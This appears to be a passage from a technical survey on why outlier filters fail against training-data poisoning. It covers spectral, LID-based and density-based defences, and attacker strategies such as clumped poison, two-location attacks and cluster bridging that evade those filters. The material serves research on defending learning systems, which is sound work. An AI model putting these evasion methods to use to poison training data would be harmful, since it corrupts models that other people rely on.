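The spectral filter can detect an inflated variance only by comparing it with the variance expected of clean data. If the defender knows the covariance of the clean data, they can rescale the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction, and the guarantee above applies. If the defender knows only that no direction has a clean variance above σ², the best possible error is of order σ√ε, and a version of the filter achieves it.

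That second guarantee does not depend on the dimension d only if σ doesn't either. In the clean data from the end of the last section's discussion of contrast, one shared Gaussian factor adds to every feature. With 10,000 features, the variance along the direction in which all features rise together is 10,001, so σ is about 100 and σ√ε is about 17 for ε = 0.03. The attack that shifts the mean by 3 is well within this bound. A defender could try to estimate the covariance from the poisoned data. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an efficient method for Gaussian data, but it requires on the order of d²/ε² points, which is about 100 billion here.

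Even with a known covariance, the filter's Gaussian guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, or about 11 million in the running example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee covers the worst case, and crude attacks are much easier to find. When the poison raises the variance in one direction from 1 to 292, that direction stands out even in a data set with fewer points than features.

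Subtler poison is more demanding. In a finite sample, clean data vary more in some directions than in others by chance, and with d features and n points the largest variance is about (1 + √(d/n))² instead of 1. Random-matrix theory gives a threshold for a shared displacement Δ to show through this noise. The top eigenvector carries information about the attacker's direction only if

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2>\sqrt{d/n}.$$

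At d = 10,000, a centroid filter mostly misses the last section's poisoned points with a displacement of 5. If these points make up 3% of the data, the left side is 0.73, and a filter that uses the top eigenvector needs about 19,000 data points before it can begin to find the direction of displacement. With fewer, the top eigenvector is essentially random. With more, the angle between it and the true direction gradually shrinks, to about 60 degrees with 30,000 points, 32 degrees with 100,000, and 10 degrees with a million.

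The same condition shows that a spectral filter does not help against a single poisoned point. Among 19,000 points with 10,000 features, one point would need a displacement of about 117 to influence the top eigenvector. A centroid filter would already remove a point that far out, since clean points lie only 100 from the centre.

### Few points and many features

Many real data sets have fewer points than these results assume. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested a range of methods on data with about as many features as points, or more features than points. The table shows average errors for Gaussian data with 500 features and 10% poison. The last row gives the calculated error expected from averaging only the clean points.

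| Method | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all points | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Mean of clean points only (expected) | 1.05 | 1.67 |

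The original spectral filter did far worse than no filter. It was set to remove points until the top eigenvalue fell below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 here. But with 500 points and 500 features, even clean data have a top eigenvalue of about 4. The filter therefore kept deleting points, and each deletion raised the expected top eigenvalue further. It stopped only when hardly any data remained. Its error of 13.49 is about the same as the error from averaging three clean points.

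Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

$$\Bigl(1+\sqrt{d/n}+\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)^2,$$

where t is a safety margin that they set to 10. With this change, the filter removed nearly all the damage that the poison had done. The error that remains is ordinary sampling error, which no filter can reduce.

The higher threshold lets a careful attacker shift the mean further. With 500 points and 500 features, the threshold is about 6, and by the same random-matrix theory, poison with a shared displacement of up to about 6.4 would stay below it. At ε = 0.1, that displacement shifts the mean by 0.64, which is less than the sampling error but many times the shift the attacker could achieve if points were plentiful. The number of features therefore affects a spectral filter through the ratio of features to points.

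Quantum entropy scoring, the other method in the table, comes from work by Dong, Hopkins and Li in 2019. It scores each point by

$$(x-\hat\mu)^{\top}U(x-\hat\mu),\qquad U=\frac{\exp(\alpha\hat\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\exp(\alpha\hat\Sigma)} .$$

The matrix U gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more, and α controls how much more. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score ranks points by their distance to the mean, as a centroid filter does. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the top eigenvector alone, as in a spectral filter. Intermediate values let the method respond to several suspicious directions at once.

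Anderson and Phillips tested the two methods on real embeddings. They collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for a piece of land and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They computed embeddings of the word with four language models, which produced between 384 and 768 features, and mixed the second meaning into the first as poison. The spectral filter failed badly with all four models, even with the corrected threshold, and it made the estimate worse when there was no poison. Quantum entropy scoring gave an estimate close to the mean of the clean embeddings, as long as it stopped after removing twice the expected share of poison.

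The unknown covariance is the likely cause. The researchers had rescaled the embeddings by a single number, which corrects their overall spread but not the differences in spread between directions, so the filter treated natural variation as poison. A shortage of points cannot be the whole explanation, because on image embeddings the spectral filter did not clearly improve on the plain mean even with many more points than features.

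A simple distance-based method did well on the same word embeddings. It estimates a centre from half the data, removes the points in the other half that are farthest from it, and averages the rest. With three of the four models it came close to the mean of the clean embeddings, which is some evidence against the view that distance is the wrong quantity to test. But nobody had placed the second meaning of "field" at an ordinary distance from the first to evade a filter. When Anderson and Phillips deliberately did so in artificial data, with a tight cluster of poison about √d from the mean, the simple method did considerably worse than the corrected spectral filter. It also did less well on image embeddings and on an older type of word embedding.

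## The view that intrinsic dimension matters, not the number of features

The examples so far have mostly used clean data that vary independently in every feature, but real data rarely do. A third explanation of why filters fail therefore holds that the difficulty of filtering depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, and that the number of features is only a rough guide to it. On this view, extra features harm a filter only if they carry noise, which gives clean points more directions in which to vary without helping to distinguish them from poisoned ones.

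### Informative and irrelevant features

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel complain in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012) that people use "curse of dimensionality" for several different problems, including distance concentration and irrelevant features that hide the relevant ones. In a tutorial from the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, they conclude that concentration is not the main problem. An outlier that deviates in every feature becomes easier to find as the number of features grows.

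A small extension of the displaced-point calculation separates the two problems. If the attacker shifts the poisoned point by c in each of r features, the signal that a centroid filter can use is, in standard deviations,

$$\frac{r c^2}{\sqrt{2d}} .$$

With d = 10,000 and c = 0.5, shifting every feature gives a signal of about 17.7, as before, but shifting only 100 features gives about 0.18. The filter easily catches the first poisoned point and misses the second, even though the clean points are the same in both cases and their distances are therefore equally concentrated.

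A filter that measured only the 100 shifted features would have a signal of 1.8, so including the other 9,900 reduces the signal by nine-tenths. Adding features helps if the number of informative ones grows faster than √d. With c = 0.5, a signal of 3 requires about 17% of features to be informative when there are 10,000, but only 1.7% when there are a million.

Zimek and colleagues ran a similar test with the local outlier factor. They drew 100,000 Gaussian points with 100 features and added an outlier whose value was 2 in some features and random in the rest. They varied how many features were set to 2 and concluded that irrelevant features can mask an outlier. By the calculation above, the outlier would have to deviate in about 14 of the 100 features to lie three standard deviations farther out than a typical point. Measuring distance only in the relevant features would help, but the attacker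 chooses those features in poisoned data, and Zimek and colleagues warn that they may differ from one outlier to another.

An irrelevant feature raises the intrinsic dimension by one if it has its own independent noise, but not if it is constant or determined by the other features. Suppose the data have 10,000 features but vary in only 20 directions, with variance 1 in each. The standard deviation of the squared distance is then √40, or about 6.3. A displacement of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance on average, which is about 4 standard deviations. If the data varied in all 10,000 directions, the same displacement would add only about 0.18 standard deviations.

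### Two ways to define it

Ding and colleagues use the doubling dimension. For a set of points P, this is the smallest number ρ such that, for every point p in P and every radius r, 2^ρ balls of radius r can cover all the points of P within 2r of p. If the points lie on a straight line, those within 2r of p lie on a segment of length 4r. Two balls of radius r cover it, so ρ = 1. For points spread evenly over a flat surface, ρ is at most proportional to the surface's own dimension. Because the condition must hold for every point and every radius, one complicated region can raise ρ for the whole data set.

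Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) instead gives each point its own value. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. At distance r, the LID of x is

$$\text{LID}_x(r)=\lim_{\eta\to0}\frac{\ln\bigl(F((1+\eta)r)/F(r)\bigr)}{\ln(1+\eta)}=\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of x itself is the limit as r goes to 0. If F(r) grows as r^m, as it does for points spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, the formula gives m. On real data the result need not be a whole number.

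Nobody knows F for real data, so researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁, …, r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)=-\Bigl(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) is 4.9 if a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.6, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, and 49 if they lie at 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. A high estimate means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, which is distance concentration around a single point. A point far outside a cluster is also at nearly equal distances from the cluster's members, so it tends to have a high estimate even if the cluster has few dimensions. LID can therefore serve as a description of the data or as an outlier score, and evidence that it works as an outlier score does not show that high intrinsic dimension makes filters fail.

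### A guarantee that leaves out the number of features

DBSCAN recognises clean data by their density, so it needs enough clean points to fill the region they come from. However many features the data have, halving the typical gap between points takes about four times as many points if they lie on a two-dimensional surface, and about a million times as many if they lie on a 20-dimensional one.

Ding and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. They assume that the clean points are independent draws from a connected, bounded region with doubling dimension ρ and width L. Write λ for the unevenness of the distribution, which is the largest ratio between the probabilities of two balls of equal size, where the ball with the smaller probability must fit inside the region. For evenly spread points on a flat surface, λ = 1. With constant probability, every ball of radius δ that fits inside the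 region contains more than m clean points, provided that the number of clean points n exceeds

$$\max\left\{\frac{\lambda m}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{aL}{\delta}\Bigr)^{\rho},\;\; \rho\,\lambda^2\Bigl(\frac{aL}{\delta}\Bigr)^{2\rho}\Bigl(\frac1\gamma\Bigr)^{\rho+2}\right\},\qquad a=\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is any number below 1/8, and d does not appear.

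The proof first covers the region with balls of half its width, then covers each of those with balls half as wide, and so on. After enough halvings, about (L/δ)^ρ balls of radius δ cover everything, which puts a lower limit on the probability of each one. The rest of the proof shows that in a large sample, all the balls simultaneously contain close to their expected share of points. The standard result depends on a measure of complexity that can be high when there are many features. Ding and colleagues avoid this by distorting distances by a factor of up to 1 ± γ, because an earlier theorem bounds the complexity of the distorted balls in terms of ρ alone.

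A second theorem applies this to poisoned data. Suppose every poisoned point lies more than δ₁ outside the clean region, and the region's boundary is smooth, with a radius of curvature of at least δ₂ everywhere. The defender sets DBSCAN's radius to δ, the smaller of δ₁ and δ₂, and requires more than m points within it. Every clean point then either has enough neighbours or lies next to a point that does, so the clean points form one cluster, and no poisoned point is close enough to join it. If there are fewer poisoned points than clean ones, the largest cluster is exactly the clean data.

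The sample this requires is enormous. If the region is ten times as wide as δ and the points are evenly spread, the formula gives about 200 million points for ρ = 2 and 400 billion for ρ = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ding and colleagues say that the bound is probably far too cautious, because it demands that the filter remove every poisoned point, and in their experiments DBSCAN worked well with much more poison than the theorem allows. The useful part is the way the bound grows. For a fixed number of poisoned points, a higher ρ calls for more clean data, so the poisoned fraction that the guarantee tolerates is lower. (Ding and colleagues count this fraction relative to the clean points.)

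The theorem's assumptions matter more than its constants. If every feature carries its own noise, ρ is about as large as d, so the guarantee still depends on the number of features. The theorem also excludes any attacker who places poison inside the clean region or just beyond its edge. Ding and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a point with a flipped label is already far from the class it is now assigned to. That is true of crude label flipping when the classes are well separated, but an attacker who expects a filter can choose points closer to that class.

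### Testing the degree against the number of features

To compare intrinsic dimension with the number of features, Ding and colleagues generated pairs of curved surfaces, one for each class, from random polynomials. They drew 5,000 points from each surface, trained on 30% of the data and tested on the rest. They added 6% poison using the min-max attack, which Koh and colleagues designed to get past filters. In one series they raised the polynomial's degree from 25 to 65 with 100 features, and in the other they raised the number of features from 50 to 200 with the degree fixed at 40.

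Most defences lost a great deal of accuracy as the degree rose. Increasing the number of features had less effect, even though the experiment increased it fourfold and the degree only 2.6-fold. This is the most direct evidence for the intrinsic-dimension view, because the experiment varied one quantity at a time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody measured the intrinsic dimension. Ding and colleagues found the doubling dimension too hard to compute and used the degree as a "rough indicator" of it. A higher degree makes a surface more folded, which can raise its doubling dimension, but it does not change how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the surface. A curve of degree 65, for example, is still one-dimensional. More folded classes are also harder to separate, so some of the accuracy loss might have occurred even without poison.

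Ding and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each filter identified poison in real data. The score combines the share of the poison that a filter removes with the share of its removals that are poison. A perfect filter scores 1. The table shows scores for Mushrooms, a data set with 112 features, as the amount of poison rose from 4% to 10%.

| Filter | Label-flipping attack | Min-max attack |
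|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| Centroid filter | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Slab filter | below 0.1 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | below 0.1 | at most 0.17 |

DBSCAN had an advantage because the defender specified how many points to remove. Intrinsic dimension cannot explain the gap between DBSCAN and the nearest-neighbour filter, since both used the same data. A more likely reason is that DBSCAN ran on each class separately, while Koh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter ignores labels.

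### Local dimension as a sign of poison

Several defences use LID to decide which points to distrust. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, studied linear regression, where the model predicts a number such as a house price. They compare each point's estimated LID with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{N-LID}(x)=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\widehat{\text{LID}}(x_i)}{\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)},$$

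where x₁, …, x_k are the neighbours of x. Poisoned points tended to have high ratios, which means that their own LID was lower than their neighbours'. The defence deletes nothing. It rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and gives a point with rescaled ratio v the weight 1 − √(2v − v²) in training. A point halfway along the scale gets a weight of only 0.13, so the method also sacrifices many clean points.

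The attack started from genuine points and moved them in whatever direction most increased the model's error. The next table shows how much three defences changed the average squared error, relative to a model with no defence, as poison rose to 20% of the training set. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points it predicts best, and Huber regression limits the influence of points with large errors.

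| Data set | Features | N-LID | TRIM | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −67% | −38% | +100% |
| Radio signals | 111 | 0% | +32% | +29% |
| Loans | 88 | −12% | −2% | +22% |
| Electrical grid | 12 | −3% | −7% | −7% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −76% | −86% | −36% |

N-LID did best on the three data sets with many features, though on the radio signals it only did as well as no defence. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise in many dimensions hid the poisoned data from Huber regression. But they did not report the intrinsic dimension of each data set, so the results cannot show whether it predicts failure better than the number of features does.

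Flipping a point's label leaves its features, and therefore its LID, unchanged, so the measure had to be adapted for classification. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) divides a point's LID estimated among points with the same label by its LID estimated among points with the other label. It also replaces ordinary distance with one that grows exponentially with squared distance, to separate intertwined classes. On images of handwritten digits, this defence reduced the average error under one label-flipping attack from 17.1% to 6.6%. On a set of acoustic recordings, it reduced the error only from 43.9% to 40.7%, and the version with ordinary distances could do worse than no defence. The defender also needed to know how the scores of clean and attacked points were distributed, for example from a simulated attack.

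*Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) applies LID to nonlinear regression and uses an unusually high value as the sign of poisoning, the opposite of the earlier sign. Because clean points far outnumber poisoned ones, BIG-LID first picks out the training points that most affect the error on a separate validation set, which gives a smaller group with a larger share of poison. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the group's LID values and gives less weight to points that probably belong to the curve with higher values. It repeats these steps many times and keeps the model with the lowest validation error, so an attacker who could also poison the validation set might distort this choice.

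With 10% poison, the attack raised the squared error of an undefended model by 24% on house prices, 29% on heart-disease data and 7% on appliance data. With 6% poison, BIG-LID kept the increase below 5% on the house and appliance data. By the 80th round, only just over half of the points BIG-LID had marked were poisoned, and removing the marked points entirely made the model worse.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the LID of its poison low, and it raised the error by less than 1%. They explain that the attack could not find good positions because a point's neighbours change as it moves, and the attacker's gradient does not account for this. This shows that one search method failed, but harmful points with ordinary LID may still exist, and an attacker could look for them in other ways.

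### When dimension varies within a data set

Intrinsic dimension can also differ from one part of a data set to another, and most outlier scores ignore this. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, start from a simplified local outlier factor, which divides a point's distance to its k-th neighbour by the same distance for each neighbour and averages the results. Their score, DAO, raises each ratio to a power:

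$$\text{DAO}_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\left(\frac{k\text{-distance}(x)}{k\text{-distance}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)} .$$

The power is there because the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power of the dimension. If a point's k-th neighbour is 1.2 times as far away as is usual nearby, the simpler score is the same in two dimensions as in 30, although the density around the point is lower by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and about 240 in the second.

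To test this, Anderberg and colleagues made 480 artificial data sets with 32 features and two clusters each. One cluster always had intrinsic dimension 8, and the other had between 2 and 32. When both had dimension 8, DAO did no better than the older scores. As the difference in dimension grew, the older scores got worse, especially the k-nearest-neighbour distance, because it tends to flag points in the higher-dimensional cluster whether or not they are outliers. Its probability of ranking a random outlier above a random ordinary point fell by almost 0.01 relative to DAO's for each extra dimension of difference. DAO therefore corrects for differences in dimension between regions, but not for high dimension itself, since a shared exponent leaves the ranking of points mostly unchanged.

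DAO also had the best average rank on 393 real data sets with between 2 and 649 features. Its advantage over the other scores was larger where LID varied more within the data set, but the correlations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.34. For every method, Anderberg and colleagues chose the k that gave the best result, which a defender without labelled outliers could not do. The outliers were natural rather than poisoned, though later researchers have applied DAO to poisoned image-text data.

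### Estimates that a few points can change

All of these methods depend on an estimate of intrinsic dimension, and a poor estimate can make their results worse. Anderberg and colleagues found that DAO, when used with an estimator based on learned probability densities, did worse in some tests than the scores it was meant to improve. They suspect that neural networks learn mostly from ordinary points and so misjudge dimension near outliers.

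A few points can also shift the estimate for an entire data set. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) examined the table in which a language model stores one vector for each word or word fragment. For Pythia-12B, an openly available model, a nearest-neighbour estimator gave an intrinsic dimension of 122, compared with 27 for a version with far fewer parameters. After Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates for models of every size in the family were between 10 and 17. The short vectors lie near the origin and act as hubs, and a few hundred of them were enough to produce the whole effect. They fill the other vectors' lists of nearest neighbours at almost equal distances, which raises the estimate.

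These hubs arose in ordinary training, but an attacker could create the same geometry. With 10,000 independent features, a few poisoned points near the centre would raise every LID estimate that uses so few neighbours. Rescaling every vector to the same length removed the distortion for most of Quemy's models. The choice of correction still mattered. For Qwen 3.8-27B, the estimate was 754 uncorrected, 74 after trimming and 34 after rescaling.

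An attacker can also lower the estimate for a chosen point. The isolated point whose five neighbours lie between 0.96 and 1 away has an estimated LID of 49. If the attacker adds one point 0.39 away from it, the estimate falls to about 5, the same as for the ordinary point in the first example. If the added point is 0.1 away, the estimate falls to about 2. Using more neighbours offers limited protection, because the estimator averages logarithms and a near-duplicate contributes a very large one.

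This may be why N-LID and BIG-LID use opposite signs to detect poisoning. An isolated poisoned point has a high LID, but one near other poisoned points can have a low LID. Weerasinghe and colleagues saw a related problem in their classification experiments when the attacker flipped 30% of the labels. The scores of flipped and clean points overlapped so much that the defence could hardly distinguish them. The researchers suspect that flipped points had begun to appear among one another's neighbours.

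## The view that coordinated attacks, not dimension, defeat the filters

Poisoned points can become neighbours by accident, but an attacker can also arrange this on purpose. The fourth explanation of why filters fail is that attackers place their poisoned points together to evade the filter, which they could do even if the data had few features.

### Attacks that ignore the filter

In their anomaly-detection paper, Paudice and colleagues found distance reliable despite the curse of dimensionality. They tested Spambase emails, using 54 word features, and the digit images, which have 784 features. They trained on only 200 emails and 800 images. They counted poison relative to the clean points, so 20% poison means 40 poisoned emails added to 200 clean ones. The table shows the classifier's error when each filter's cut-off is set at the 99th percentile of trusted data's scores.

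| | Emails (54 features) | Digits (784 features) |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% poison, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| 20% poison, distance to fifth neighbour | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% poison, local outlier factor | 11.1% | 7.9% |

On the emails, the fifth-neighbour filter gave the same error at every level of poison from zero to 20%, which suggests that it removed all the poison. On the digits, some damage remained after filtering. The local outlier factor did best on the emails and worst on the digits, where its error reached 15.5% with a stricter cut-off. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating densities when there are many features, so dimension may have had some effect even here.

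The attack was easy to catch because its only objective was to maximise damage. A linear classifier's prediction depends on a weighted sum of the features, and the penalty for a badly fitted point grows without limit as that sum grows. The attack therefore placed its points as far out as the permitted feature values allowed.

Flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails did less harm than the damage-maximising attack without a filter, but more once a filter was in place. With 20% poison, random flipping raised the error to 18.0%, and the damage-maximising attack raised it to 19.5%. A filter that measured the distance to the nearest of 20 trusted points reduced these errors to 14.9% and 11.6% respectively.

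These results depend on trusted data. The filters measured distances only to trusted points, so poisoned points could not count as one another's neighbours. The trusted sets were also as large as the training sets. As Koh and colleagues point out, a defender with plenty of trusted data can train on those data alone. The experiment shows that distances can still carry useful information with 784 features, but most defenders would have fewer trusted points or none.

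### An attacker who expects a filter

Koh and colleagues gave the defender no trusted data and tested five filters: the centroid filter, the slab filter, the nearest-neighbour filter with k = 5, a loss filter and a subspace filter. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that the model fits worst. The subspace filter finds enough of the data's main directions to account for 95% of the total squared length, then removes the points farthest from the subspace those directions span.

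Each filter removed 5% of every class, and the attacker could add at most three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. A perfect filter could therefore have removed all the poison if the attacker had divided it evenly between the classes. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded the filters, so they designed new attacks. They ran the filters one at a time, and the last column shows the error under whichever filter worked best.

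| Data set | Clean training points | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

On Enron, 1% poison raised the error to 13%. Koh and colleagues speculate that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. One of their results suggests that the number of features isn't the only factor. When they used all ten digits instead of two, still with 784 features, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% under the loss filter and 15.2% under the centroid filter.

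### Points that vouch for one another

A nearest-neighbour filter treats a point as normal if other points are close to it, so poisoned points placed close together can make one another look normal. Suppose there are 1,000 clean points with two Gaussian features of variance 1, and an attacker puts 30 poisoned points at almost the same spot, 1,000 units away. Each poisoned point is then very close to its fifth neighbour. A filter that removes the 5% of points farthest from their fifth neighbour will remove 51 clean points and none of the poison, which moves the mean by 29 units. The same thing would happen with 10,000 features.

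The local outlier factor has the same weakness, since every point in the clump is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours. A larger k helps only if it exceeds the number of poisoned points in the clump. On IMDB, the attacker could add 750 points in total, so k might have to be several hundred. Measuring distances only to trusted points, as Paudice and colleagues did, prevents the problem.

Clumping also helps poisoned points evade the subspace and loss filters. If enough poisoned points lie in one direction, it becomes one of the main directions of the data, and the subspace filter no longer flags them. A model reduces its total loss more by fitting a whole clump than by fitting one stray point, so the clump may have a low loss. A spectral filter might do better because it searches along the main directions instead of away from them, but Koh and colleagues did not test their attacks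 against one.

A defender could delete repeated points, but the attacker can add a little noise to make each copy different. This is harder when the features must be whole numbers, as word counts are. Koh and colleagues first found poisoned points with fractional values, then randomly rounded each value up or down. With many features, this scatters the copies. If 1,000 features each have the value 0.1 and each rounds up to 1 a tenth of the time, two copies will differ in about 180 features and lie about 13 units apart. More features thus make coordination harder when values must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues addressed this by using each rounded point two or three times and by choosing points that needed little rounding.

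The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added almost nothing to the defence. Koh and colleagues report that one of their attacks would have been just as effective without these filters. An earlier version of that attack, which chose each poisoned point separately and often left the points far apart, never raised the error on the Enron dataset above 10%. That version also lacked other improvements, so coordination may explain only part of the difference.

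### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clumping the poison need not weaken an attack on two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. The proof assumes that the filter permits a fixed set of points for each class and that each set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An attacker can then produce any model achievable with permitted points by placing poison at just two locations, one for each class, without using more poison in total.

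The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine, which penalises a point x with label y (+1 or −1) by max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), where θ is the model's weights. Training also penalises large weights, to a degree set by λ. Leaving aside points exactly on the boundary of the penalty, the trained weights satisfy

$$\lambda\theta=\sum_{\text{clean}}y_i x_i+\sum_{\text{poison}}y_j x_j ,$$

where the sums include only points with a positive penalty. The poison affects the model only through the second sum. If the attacker moves all the poisoned points in one class to their average position, the sum stays the same. The average also has a positive penalty, and it lies in the permitted set because the set is convex.

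For logistic regression, the argument uses a weighted average and may require a fractional number of copies. An attack on a support vector machine with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) locations. The theorem does not involve the number of features.

The centroid, slab, loss and subspace filters each permit a convex set of points. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but a tight clump of poisoned points passes it anyway. In practice, the poison can alter the permitted set somewhat, because the defender fits the filter to data that include it. Koh and colleagues expect this to help the attacker, since concentrated points tend to shift the filter towards accepting points where they are.

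Replacing poisoned points with copies of their average can even bring them closer to the class centre without weakening the attack. Suppose 100 poisoned points have the same label and each lies 100 units from the class centre, in directions perpendicular to one another. Their average is only 10 units from the centre, but 100 copies of it have the same effect on the support vector machine. The attacker can then move the copies farther out, still within the filter's limit, and do more damage.

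### The room inside the radius

Clumping poisoned points together does not help them pass the centroid filter. If they make up 3% of a class and lie at the permitted radius r, they move the class mean by only 0.03r, so the filter hardly changes. Each point passes because it is within the radius, and would pass without the others. The slab filter is similarly stable when there is little poison, but with ten times as much, an attacker can turn the line between the class means and so change what the filter measures. For both filters, the damage depends mostly on how much room they leave for poisoned points, and dimension can increase that room.

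In the Gaussian example, poison that made up 3% of the data and lay at an ordinary distance moved the mean by only 0.04 with two features but by 3 with 10,000. Coordinated poison gets past a nearest-neighbour filter in both cases, but if the defender also uses a centroid filter, the poison can do serious harm only with 10,000 features.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measure this room by the width W of the permitted set along the weights of the model trained on clean data. For the support vector machine, and leaving out the penalty on large weights, they show that

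$$\text{error on clean data}\;\le\; L+\varepsilon\,(1+W),$$

where L is the clean model's average penalty on clean data and ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean points. Training chooses the model with the lowest total penalty, so the poisoned model's total cannot exceed what the clean model would incur on the same data. The number of features matters only through L and W. This is an upper limit, so a large W leaves room for a damaging attack but does not prove that one exists.

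Their experiments with unfiltered data show that the room for poison within the permitted set can have different effects on tasks with the same number of features. Adding 3% poison raised the error by 2.4 percentage points for telling ones from sevens, but by 6.6 for telling fours from nines. Both tasks use 784-pixel images, but fours and nines are closer together relative to the width of the permitted set.

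Koh and colleagues found little sign that having many features helps an attacker by making it easier for the model to overfit the poison. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) normally reduces overfitting, but under the centroid filter it generally made their attacks on Enron more damaging. They suggest that the penalty made the model less able to fit the clean points and the poison at the same time.

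### What filters cost the attacker

A filter that an attacker can evade may still be worth using. Without the centroid filter or some other limit on distance, an attacker could place points far enough away to change the model almost arbitrarily. Koh and colleagues also found that the slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on each data set they tested it on. Together, the centroid and slab filters protect MNIST-1-7 well enough that Steinhardt and colleagues could prove a low limit on the damage from small amounts of poison.

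The filters helped much less on Enron. Suya and colleagues found that 3% poison raised the error to 34.8% without a filter and 28.8% with the centroid and slab filters together. The filters made the permitted set about eleven times narrower relative to the gap between the classes, but they reduced the increase in error by only a fifth.

Filters also force the attacker to do more work. Koh and colleagues found that changing labels alone was much less effective than choosing the features too. Still, their fastest attack took only 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the error on the Enron dataset to 17%, though the attacker had the clean training data and the test set, which a real attacker might lack. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter became much more effective, but the attacks still got past the other four filters.

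Another way to evade a filter is to make each poisoned point less extreme and add more of them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that this may cost little when the data come from many identical sensors, since one vulnerability could let an attacker control them all. Two of the researchers had also worked on the anomaly-detection paper. Their new attack maximises

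$$\alpha\,(\text{damage})-(1-\alpha)\,(\text{risk of detection}),$$

so a lower α gives a stealthier attack. Stealth reduced the damage to undefended models. But when α was 0.1, most of the defences they tested left the model with a larger error than no defence at all, because they removed useful clean points and kept the poison. These defences were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which applies a spectral method to the gradients of the training examples. None of them filters by distance, and the attack was not tailored to any of them.

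### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Filters can also fail when the data has few features. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on tabular data and tests whether outlier detectors can find the poisoned rows, which made up 2% of the total. One table contains census records with 14 features and the other contains forest records with 54. DBSCAN flagged 18% of the poisoned census rows but 56% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. On the forest data it flagged 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 2% of the rows in each table. None of them were poisoned, so it evidently rated the poison as less unusual than many clean rows. Flagging the same number of rows at random would have caught about ten poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest data.

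Attackers have also evaded filters in malware detection. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which two targeted attacks got past the centroid filter, one succeeding 91% of the time with 15% contamination. It also describes an attack on software that groups malware into families, in which attackers merged 40 clusters into one by adding 5% poison that formed bridges between them. The same method could work against a filter like DBSCAN, which keeps the largest cluster, because a bridge could join a clump of poison to the clean data.

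Some newer defences try to use the attacker's coordination to detect the poison. *SAGE* (2026) compares training examples with a small set that people have verified as clean or poisoned, so finding a few poisoned examples can expose others like them. An attacker could respond by making the poison more varied or more similar to clean data, but the paper leaves tests of such attacks to future work.

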